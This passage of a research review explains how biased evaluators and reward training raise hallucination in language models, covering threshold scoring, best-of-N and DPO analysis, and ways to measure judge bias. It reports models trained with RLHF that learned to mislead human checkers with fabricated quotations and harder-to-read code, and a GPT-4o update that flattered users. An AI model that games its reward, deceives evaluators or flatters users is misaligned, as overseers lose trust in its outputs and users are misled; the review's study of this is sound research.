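The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls these questions "open rubric". It also offers an equivalent rule in which a mistake earns 0 and abstaining earns t. At t = 0.75, the answer held at 60% confidence earns 0.6 on average and abstaining earns 0.75, so abstaining is still the better choice.

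The *Nature* paper adds evidence that the incentive affects real comparisons. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer mistakes. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it found that its answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer false answers but also fewer correct ones, so the safeguard would lower their scores on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

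Threshold scoring depends on a grader that can recognise a false answer. Kalai and colleagues note that four of their ten benchmarks use language models as graders, and these may mark some bluffs as correct. A judge like the one in the gating example accepts 96% of true answers and 75% of false ones. With t = 0.75, a guess that is certainly false therefore has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining. Any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average, so the penalty no longer deters guessing, even though the scoring rule is sound.

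### Do models respond to the price?

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer does not seem to be enough to make it abstain when it should. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions with a stated penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice on most questions. Adding an instruction to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

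On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%. When a wrong answer loses 10 points, a model should be at least 91% confident before it answers. Wang and colleagues averaged the model's results over penalties of 10 and above, scaled to make the penalties comparable, and got a score of −0.54. When they themselves discarded every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold, the score rose to −0.09.

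Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their own uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it. The results on this exam support only the second part of that conclusion. The models' stated confidence was far too high, with an average calibration error of at least 47 percentage points in every model. Even with the outside rule, all ten models scored lower than the 0 they would have got by abstaining on every question.

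This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument, which is about what developers train and select models to do. Models tuned for benchmarks without penalties for wrong answers would probably keep guessing even when a prompt mentions a penalty. But it does mean that developers need to train models to act on a stated threshold.

Such training has had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticizes most earlier methods for using one fixed penalty, which gives a model a single level of risk tolerance. Wu and colleagues had earlier tried training with thresholds stated in the prompt, but this did not produce different behaviour at different thresholds. The 2026 paper proposes to overcome this by training the model to decide directly whether to answer at the stated target.

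Good calibration may not require a very large model. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models with about 4 billion parameters can match the calibration of frontier models. Less knowledge can even make it easier for a model to decide whether to answer. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to judge whether that is enough to answer correctly.

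### Empty caution

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, points out that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. But an evaluator that counted only errors would give its top mark to a model that always said "I don't know". Threshold scoring gives that model 0, so a model that can identify some of the questions it would answer correctly can score higher by answering only those.

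Rewarding hedges is riskier than rewarding abstention, because a policy gives up almost nothing by hedging. It can put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of every answer, including those it knows. When Fein and colleagues removed the uncertainty bias from their reward models' activations, the models preferred a hedged truth to a direct falsehood much more often. But on questions they had ranked correctly, they now preferred the hedged version of the correct answer to the direct one in 24% to 45% of comparisons, depending on the model and question set. Before the correction, the three Skywork models had done so in fewer than 10%. The models still chose the direct answer most of the time, but training on these rewards would do less to encourage a policy to answer directly when it is right.

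Hedged answers are also hard to classify under threshold scoring, which has categories only for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If a grader marks "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" as correct and "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney" as an abstention, the policy can make a hedged guess on every question without risking a penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories are incomplete.

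Comparing the error rates of hedged and direct answers distinguishes useful hedging from empty caution. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are false. If it hedges all 100, the hedges don't help the reader find the false ones. If it hedges 30 and 15 of those are false, the error rate is 50% for hedged answers and about 7% (5 of 70) for direct ones.

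## How does optimising against a biased evaluator add hallucinations?

A biased evaluator changes a policy only when someone uses its scores to select answers or train the policy. High-scoring answers then become more common, and so do false answers if they are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. Shapira and colleagues derive the size of this effect for agreement with a user's mistakes, but their formulas hold for any measurable property g of an answer. For example, g can be 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one, or the number of false claims in an answer.

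### Training as reweighting

Reward training usually maximises

average reward − (1/β) × drift

where drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original model. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β makes drift cheaper, so training can push the policy further towards high scores.

For each prompt, the policy that maximises this quantity gives an answer the probability

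original probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the original policy's answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealised picture, training only reweights answers that the original policy could already write. The new rate of g is therefore the average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate gives the first theorem:

change in g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

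Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so

change in g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

Suppose a policy answers a question falsely 20% of the time, and the evaluator gives every false answer one point more than every true one. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16. Training multiplies the odds of a false answer by e^β here, so the exact result is easy to calculate.

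| Pressure β | False answers, approximation | False answers, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| 1 | 36.0% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 64.9% |

At β = 1, a one-point advantage doubles the share of false answers. A ten-point advantage at β = 0.1 has the same effect, so β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

The result also depends on how much the policy's answers to the same question vary. If it answers the question falsely only 1% of the time, β = 1 raises that to 2.7%. If a 20% false rate comes from the policy always answering one question in five falsely and the rest correctly, reweighting changes nothing, because no question has both true and false answers to reweight. The formula applies to each prompt separately, and it predicts the largest increase in false answers on questions the policy sometimes gets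 right and sometimes gets wrong.

Optimisation can increase the share of false answers even when the evaluator scores them lower on average than true ones. Suppose 20% of answers are false at first. All true answers score 0, nine in ten false answers score −1, and the remaining false answers are unusually polished and score 4. False answers then average −0.5. Light optimisation (β = 0.1) lowers the false rate slightly, to 19.4%, but at β = 1 it rises to 59.1%, because the polished false answers get a weight of e^4, or about 55. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. A developer could therefore see fewer false answers after a short training run and more after a long one.

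The same formula covers the indirect effect of a preference for length. If longer answers contain more false claims, the number of false claims covaries positively with the reward.

### Selecting the best of N drafts

Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let U be an answer's reward quantile, the share of the policy's answers that score no higher. An answer wins if the other N − 1 drafts all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Any of the N drafts can be the winner, so selection multiplies the answer's original probability by N × U^(N−1). The change is

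change in g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This is exact if no two drafts tie for the top score. With N = 16, the multiplier is about 14 for an answer at the 99th percentile and 1/2,048 for the median answer, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring answers.

Suppose 20% of the answers to a question are false, and the score has nothing to do with truth except that 40% of the top-scoring tenth are false. The false share of the other nine tenths must then be 17.8%. The winner of 16 drafts comes from the top tenth with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or 81.5%. The false rate after selection is therefore

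0.815 × 40% + 0.185 × 17.8% = 35.9%

When the evaluator picks from two drafts, 22.0% of the selected answers are false. This rises to 25.4% with four drafts and almost 40% with 64. An ordinary test of the evaluator might not cause much concern, because it ranks a random true answer above a random false one about 44% of the time, only a little worse than chance.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers predicts whether optimisation raises or lowers sycophancy. They measured the gap for each prompt on 128 answers, half written to agree and half to correct, then grouped the prompts by which kind scored higher and ran best-of-N on them. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A policy trained on a reward with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, was also more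 sycophantic than before that training.

Selection was bound to follow the reward scores to some extent. The useful finding is that a reward gap measured on answers written for the test predicted how selection changed another model's ordinary answers. The falls in false agreement matter too, because the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The same reward model can reduce false agreement on many questions and increase it on others.

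The theory assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, which real training only approximates. It also does not account for the fact that a habit learned on one prompt can carry over to another.

### When the judge only passes or fails answers

A pass/fail judge gives many drafts the same score, so the quantile formula does not apply directly. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, work out the case of a judge that never rejects a true answer. If p is the share of true answers and α is the share of false answers the judge accepts, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α) as N grows. A judge that also rejects some true answers needs one more factor:

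ceiling = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

The lenient gate described earlier had a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25. If 80% of the policy's answers are true, then 0.768 / 0.918, or 83.7%, of the answers that pass the gate are true. The system chooses at random among the answers that pass, so its accuracy cannot exceed 83.7%, even with a thousand drafts. Two drafts already reach 83.4%.

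Swapping the two figures, to give the judge a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.96, raises the ceiling to 96.2%, and 16 drafts reach 95.7%. This judge rejects most true answers, but another draft can replace a rejected one. More drafts cannot make up for false answers that a judge accepts.

The lenient gate does not add hallucinations, though. It would add them only if it accepted a larger share of false answers than of true ones, which could happen on questions where the false answers are better written. Selecting by a graded score can add more hallucinations, because the score can rank one accepted answer above another for its style.

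Agrawal and colleagues found similar leniency in process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of incorrect ones, while Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95.4% and rejected 30.7%. They partly blame the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset, 73.1% of the steps are correct although only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, so a model that accepts nearly every step is usually right. When they trained a reward model to rank correct steps above plausible wrong ones, it rejected 52.9% of incorrect steps instead of 30.7%, and best-of-N accuracy improved.

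### Preference pairs in which the false answer wins

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer is false, training on the pair directly reinforces that falsehood.

Chaduvula and colleagues studied this in seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They took preference pairs from the Skywork collection and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three errors while sounding fluent and confident. The balanced mixture had 45,000 pairs.

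They compared standard DPO with a modified version, F-DPO. It swaps the labels of any pair in which the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true. It also demands a wider margin whenever a pair contains one true and one false answer. The loss for a pair is

−ln sigmoid(c × (m − λ × d))

Here m is how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers, and c is a constant. After the swaps, d is 1 if only the preferred answer is true and 0 if both are true or both are false. Setting λ to zero gives standard DPO.

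In standard DPO, a pair has less influence as m grows. With c = 0.1, a pair with m = 20 has only 12% of its maximum influence. The main F-DPO experiments use λ = 100, which would keep the same pair's influence close to its maximum. F-DPO therefore continues to move the policy towards the true answer at values of m where standard DPO would have much less effect.

GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10. The table shows the hallucination rate, the percentage of answers that scored below 5.

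| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. Those two started with by far the highest rates, so even imperfect preferences may have been better than their earlier behaviour. F-DPO produced fewer hallucinations than standard DPO in all seven models, although Gemma-2-2B still had a higher rate than before training.

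Some of the increases could be chance. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 test answers. If there were 500, standard DPO added only four hallucinated answers for Qwen2.5-14B and ten for Gemma-2-9B. The increases for Qwen2-7B (28 answers) and Gemma-2-2B (22) are harder to attribute to chance.

Chaduvula and colleagues also tested the two changes separately on five of the models. The table again gives hallucination rates in per cent.

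| Model | Standard DPO | Swapped labels only | Wider margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

Swapping the labels gives the clearest evidence about the cause because it leaves the answers unchanged. It lowered the rate in all five models, and in the four whose rates standard DPO had raised, it brought the rate back to about its starting level or below. This is what one would expect if pairs with a false winner had caused the rise. The wider margin helped more than the swap in four of the five models, but it also gives extra weight to truth across the whole dataset.

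F-DPO does not correct pairs in which both answers are false. The training set contained 10,000 such pairs, which still teach the policy to prefer the more appealing false answer. Removing them lowered the hallucination rate for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B but raised it for the other three models tested, so it's unclear whether these pairs are harmful overall.

The main weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results. A policy could score better by learning what GPT-4o-mini rates as factual, including where those ratings are wrong. GPT-4o-mini's factuality score also seems to measure more than truth. One test prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The standard policy's compliant answer got 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts, while the F-DPO policy's refusal got 9.

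Some other evidence depends less on that judge. Human ratings of a sample of answers correlated at 0.8 with GPT-4o-mini's scores. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions whose multiple-choice version needs no judge. The model's accuracy in choosing the single correct answer fell from 50.0% to 47.2% after standard DPO and rose to 58.5% after F-DPO. But a second multiple-choice measure rose slightly after standard DPO, from 35.7% to 36.2%.

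GPT-4o-mini also graded the models' responses to AlpacaEval's 805 general requests. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in six of the seven models, mostly from a very low level. F-DPO had a lower rate than standard DPO in every model except Qwen3-8B, where the rate rose from 2.0% to 3.0%.

There is fairly good evidence that preference training can increase hallucination, but the size of the increase in ordinary training is uncertain. It depends on how often the preference pairs favour the false answer. Chaduvula and colleagues built their own mixture of pairs, partly from planted errors, so that rate may differ in ordinary training data.

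### False answers can become harder to detect

The ceiling for a pass/fail judge assumes that its specificity stays fixed. Training can lower it by changing what the false answers look like. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this change in human evaluators. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for training on a reward learned from people's preferences.)

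They trained a version of Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One run used a reward model trained on human ratings of such arguments, and another used one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They also trained a version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B to write programs, rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A pilot study had found that human evaluators usually relied on a few simple tests, so this reward approximated their judgment.

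People then checked answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, all answers | False answers approved before | False answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
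| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of their answers. In the first run, evaluators rejected 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% after. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the drop.

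The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Depending on the run, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after training.

The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. In one answer about open-access journals, the model fabricated quotations containing economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for. One program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

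A control run suggests that the flawed reward was responsible. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. A method of detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal activations worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it was little better than chance on the models from this experiment.

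The models were small and their evaluators had little time, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would mislead a careful expert. They do show that an evaluator's specificity can be much lower after the model is trained than before, and that human approval can rise while accuracy stays almost the same.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A related failure reached a deployed product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

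OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in an explanation reproduced on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a longer account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said its changes had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

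The covariance formula shows how this could happen. When training uses a weighted sum of rewards, the sum's covariance with sycophancy is the weighted sum of the individual rewards' covariances. Suppose the covariance is −0.04 for the main reward and +0.06 for user ratings. With weights of 70% and 30%, the total is −0.01, so light optimisation pressure reduces sycophancy. With equal weights, the total is +0.01, so the same pressure increases sycophancy even though neither reward has changed.

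*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem before the update launched, and that testers were told to focus on tone and style. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because of favourable results in A/B tests, which compare versions on real users. User approval had therefore influenced both the training reward and the decision to launch. If users like agreement in the short term, an A/B test will tend to favour the same behaviour that their ratings reinforced.

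OpenAI's explanation is credible because the company could see its own training process, but it is not a controlled experiment. It also concerns sycophancy and does not include a rate of false statements. An assistant that validates a user's mistaken beliefs is more likely to give false answers, but much of the behaviour OpenAI described was emotional rather than factual.

### Rewarding only the final answer

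Rewarding correct answers instead of preferred ones removes the evaluator's stylistic bias, but it may not prevent hallucinations. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) argue that reinforcement learning can increase hallucinations even when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right.

The first two columns of results show the percentage of truthful answers existing models gave on TruthfulQA and HalluQA (a Chinese benchmark). The last column shows the percentage of correct choices on HaluEval, where a model has to pick the factual answer from two candidates.

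| Model | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 59.1 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2 | 51.1 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 53.1 | 62.6 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4 | 56.0 | 70.2 |

DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its predecessor on all three tests, while OpenAI's did better. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward, because the models in each pair may differ in other ways.

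The paper's most extreme results are its least reliable. Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did extremely badly. One chose correctly on only 11.6% of the HaluEval questions, where guessing between two candidates should give about 50%. A score so far below chance may mean that the model often failed to answer in the required form, so it is weak evidence that the model lacked the facts. These smaller models also learned by copying reasoning, so their results don't directly test reward training.

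Li and Ng offer three theoretical reasons for a rise in hallucinations. If a model gets a hard question right once in 100 attempts, the other 99 provide no signal, which makes training erratic. The model must also keep trying varied answers to find the right one, and many of those will be false. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer always gets zero reward, so training has no better answer to reinforce. This last reason explains why a false answer persists, but not why false answers become more common.

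The covariance formula predicts that false final answers should become rarer on a training question, because they receive less reward than true ones. Any increase in hallucination therefore has to come from something the reward doesn't measure, or from habits that carry over to other questions. It could come from the reasoning before the answer, for example. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and found that most of the errors came from incorrect reasoning steps.

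The model could also learn a general habit of guessing, which improves results under the exam-style scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The idealised formula assumes that training can pick out the true answer to each question, but a model that cannot tell which of its guesses is true can still score higher by guessing more often.

Li and Ng's remedy is to reward the reasoning as well as the final answer. Their method splits the reasoning into sentences and scores each one +1 if supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. It adds the average score to the reward for the final answer, and a further adjustment discourages false sentences even when the final answer is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions with passages from Wikipedia. The model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2%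 to 58.4%, and its accuracy on HaluEval from 48.0% to 83.0%. On HaluEval and a maths test, the method also outperformed training on the final-answer reward alone.

This suggests checking the intermediate claims helps. But the checker, HHEM-2.1, is itself a trained model, so the policy gets a reward for any false sentence the checker wrongly accepts as supported.

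## How is evaluator bias measured?

Models tend to write more clearly about subjects on which they are accurate, so an evaluator that prefers well-written answers may be responding to either style or accuracy. To distinguish the two, researchers write test answers in which style and accuracy vary independently, or collect ordinary answers and estimate each effect statistically.

### Four versions of one answer

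The basic test uses questions with known answers and has five steps:

1. Write a plain true answer, and change one fact to make a plain false one. Then make a styled version of each, for example by adding headings and bold text.
2. Check that the styling left the facts alone and that both false versions contain the same error.
3. Shuffle the answers. If the evaluator compares two at a time, show each pair in both orders or randomise which comes first.
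4. Record the evaluator's scores or choices.
5. Ask people to choose between the same pairs.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests for a preference for markdown using 500 pairs of answers. GPT-4.1 mini wrote each answer in markdown, then made a plain copy by deleting only the markup. A program confirmed that one version contained valid markdown and the other contained none, and the researchers read 50 random pairs to check that no information had changed. For each question, the bias is the score of the markdown version minus the score of the plain version.

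Testing whether this bias can outweigh a false claim requires all four versions. The mean scores below, on a scale of 0 to 10, are invented for illustration.

| | Plain | Styled | Gain from style |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 6.8 | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| False | 5.2 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| Gain from truth | 1.6 | 1.0 | |

Style adds 1.4 points to an answer's score on average and truth adds 1.3, so the styled false answer scores 0.1 points higher on average than the plain true one. This lead always equals the average gain from style minus the average gain from truth.

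Style also raises the marks of the false answers more than those of the true ones, a difference the toy score did not include. Polished writing may make the errors harder to notice, or the evaluator may rarely give marks above 8, which would leave the true answers less room to gain.

Suppose individual scores vary around these means with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier examples. The evaluator picks the true answer in 87% of comparisons between plain answers and 76% of comparisons between styled ones. When a plain true answer is compared with a styled false one, it picks the true answer only 47% of the time. JudgeBiasBench concentrates on this last kind of conflict, but uses overall quality instead of truth.

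With 100 questions, the average gain from style has a standard error of about 0.1, so a gain of 1.4 is far too large to be chance. The styled false answer's 0.1-point lead has a standard error of about 0.14, so it could easily be chance. A study of this size could show that the evaluator is biased, but not that style affects its scores more than truth does.

Human choices help show how much of the evaluator's preference is excessive. With these scores, the evaluator would choose the styled version of a true answer 78% of the time. If people chose it 60% of the time, the other 18 points would be hard to justify as readability. Soumik made this kind of comparison for markdown. For pairs of one true and one false answer, the answer key is a better standard than human choices because assertive or well-argued falsehoods mislead people too, as Hosking, Wen and their colleagues found.

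### Edits that change more than style

A language model usually writes the styled versions and may also change their content. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4o remove surface patterns from texts while keeping their meaning, and had a second model check every edit. In an audit of 100 approved edits, only 94 had kept the correct label. The texts were not answers to factual questions, but the result suggests that an automatic check lets some bad edits through.

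Even a few such edits can matter. Suppose the model that adds the styling also corrects the error in 6 of 100 false answers. In the table, styled answers score 1.0 point higher when they are true, so these corrections would raise the average score for styled false answers by 0.06 points, more than half of their 0.1-point lead over plain true answers.

Rewriting can also introduce unintended changes, such as smoother grammar. To correct for this in tests of verbosity and emoji, Liu and colleagues also make a matched control rewrite and subtract its effect. For length, formatting and confidence, they rewrite answers in both directions. If adding markdown raised the score by 1.4 points and a control rewrite raised it by 0.5, markdown would account for only 0.9 points.

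The planted errors must also be chosen carefully. An evaluator will penalise "Sydney is the capital of Australia" more than a wrong date in the history of Australia's parliament. If the test contains only glaring errors, truth will appear to affect the score much more than style does, and the result will not apply to the subtle errors that a good model makes. The 1.3 points for truth in the table therefore depend on the chosen errors as well as on the evaluator.

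### Sensitivity and specificity by style

Instead of planting errors, developers can sample answers from their own model and have experts check the facts. They then count how many true and false answers the evaluator accepts. This tests the evaluator on the errors that matter in use, but it can take a lot of expert time (Jain's labelling took 200 hours), and the true and false answers may differ in ways other than truth.

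Splitting the results by style is important. Suppose half of the answers are styled, and a gate accepts any answer that scores more than 7. The scores are the illustrative ones above, again with a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42% | 96% |
| Styled | 82% | 54% |
| All | 62% | 75% |

The gate accepts 46% of styled false answers but only 42% of plain true ones. Someone who saw only the bottom row might expect the gate to reject three-quarters of false answers, but it rejects neither styled nor plain false answers at that rate. If the model later writes everything in the favoured style, the gate's specificity drops to 54% even though the evaluator hasn't changed. This is one reason an evaluator that passes an audit may still give poor results in training.

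### Regression on surface features

Regression estimates how much each feature contributes to the score when several vary at once. A simple version is

score = c + a × correctness + b₁ × length + b₂ × headings + remainder

where c is a constant. Fitting this equation to a collection of scored answers gives the weights a, b₁ and b₂. The method works on ordinary answers and can cover many features, so it is much cheaper than making controlled edits for each one.

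The main weakness of regression is that it can attribute the effect of one feature to another that is correlated with it. Suppose an evaluator scores true answers 2 points higher than false ones and ignores length. Half of the answers are true. True answers average 300 words and false ones average 200, with a standard deviation of 100 words within each group. A regression of score on length alone gives 0.4 points per 100 words, although the evaluator has no length bias. Adding correctness to the regression reduces the weight of length to zero.

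That correction requires reliable fact labels, and the answers may differ in unmeasured ways, such as how fully they respond to the request. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes some of these differences, as it did when Fein and colleagues measured length bias. Like reward training, regression cannot separate two features that always occur together.

Liu and colleagues use a related measure to decide which biases to correct in a given dataset. They calculate the covariance between the reward and a reward model's internal signal for each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and hedging, and combine it with an estimate of how much correcting each attribute would change the scores. The calculation needs little data and no labels for which answer is better. With 100 examples from each part of a benchmark, the method picked the same attributes as with the full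 collection in 89% of trials, and with 200 examples it did so in 97%. But without labels, the method cannot distinguish a reward that follows an attribute itself from one that follows answer quality when good answers tend to have that attribute, so consistent results do not show that the chosen attributes are biases.

### Searching for unknown biases

Controlled edits and regression both require researchers to name the features they want to test. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automate the search for biases that nobody has listed. Their method starts with seven known biases and repeats the following steps, for at most four rounds:

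1. A large "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in each of a set of preference pairs to appeal to a randomly chosen bias from the list.
2. The judge under test chooses between the answers and explains its choices.
3. Where the judge chose wrongly, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases and merges the duplicates.
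5. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate test set to appeal to each proposed bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

The test set is JudgeBench, whose pairs have objectively correct labels in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The biases found in this way include overvaluing new or unusual information and preferring answers that match a source's exact wording, even when other answers are just as good. Both could favour hallucinations, since an invented detail is often novel and a false answer can repeat the source's phrases.

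Tapwal and colleagues found that a judge's explanations are doubtful evidence of its real reasons. But the method uses them only to suggest biases, and then tests each suggested bias on new answers.

Lai and colleagues ran the search on seven open judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and confirmed 14 to 48 biases in each. The rewrites for the confirmed biases raised the average error rate from 42.5% to 49.4%. Maths had the lowest error rates before rewriting and the largest average rise, 11.1 points. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the search found fewer biases in the larger judges.

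The number of confirmed biases is probably too high. A bias counts as confirmed if the error rate rises at all, with no test of statistical significance, so some proposed biases will pass by chance. Rewriting could also raise the error rate by making the judge's verdicts more random, without biasing them in any direction. Completely random verdicts would have an error rate of 50%, close to the 49.4% that the rewrites produced.

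But randomness cannot easily explain every result. On coding questions, the error rate of Llama 3.1-8B rose from 52.4% to 61.5%, further from the rate expected by chance. Lai and colleagues also report checks that ruled out longer answers and altered conclusions as the cause. A control rewrite that appealed to no particular bias would show how much of the rise comes from rewriting alone.

JudgeBench-Pro is a harder test built with the same method and checked by strong models and people. Four of the five powerful models tested as judges did no better on it than random guessing. This is evidence that answers written to mislead capable judges can succeed, but it does not show how often ordinary answers mislead them.

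### Benchmarks that set style against quality

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs better and worse answers to prompts about chat, code, maths and safety. Each answer comes in three levels of style, which differ in length and formatting, so each pair has nine combinations of style. The benchmark's "hard" score is accuracy on the three combinations in which the worse answer has the higher level of style.

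Liu and colleagues also built a test called Arena-StyleConflict from real conversations. They started with about 140,000 human votes between pairs of chatbot answers and kept English, single-turn conversations without code in which the voter had a clear preference. From these they sampled 1,000 pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much markdown.

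The table shows the percentage of times each of five open reward models chose the better answer on each of the two tests, before any correction. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | RM-Bench hard, all | Chat | Code | Maths | Safety | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60 | 32 | 55 | 49 | 84 | 23 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 49 | 33 | 26 | 26 | 94 | 36 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 45 | 17 | 24 | 32 | 79 | 20 |
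| InternLM2-7B | 58 | 19 | 25 | 67 | 77 | 51 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 51 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 90 | 34 |
| Average | 53 | 26 | 32 | 41 | 85 | 33 |

The reward models' average hard score of 53%, close to what guessing would produce, combines very different results. They chose the right answer about one time in four in chat and more than four times in five in safety. The average mostly reflects how many prompts of each kind the benchmark contains.

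The safety results may be high because a different surface feature helps there. Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologetic and refusing phrases were strongly associated with the preferred answer in the safety part of RewardBench 2. If RM-Bench is similar, a reward model could do well on safety by rewarding refusals, even if it also rewards long and heavily formatted text.

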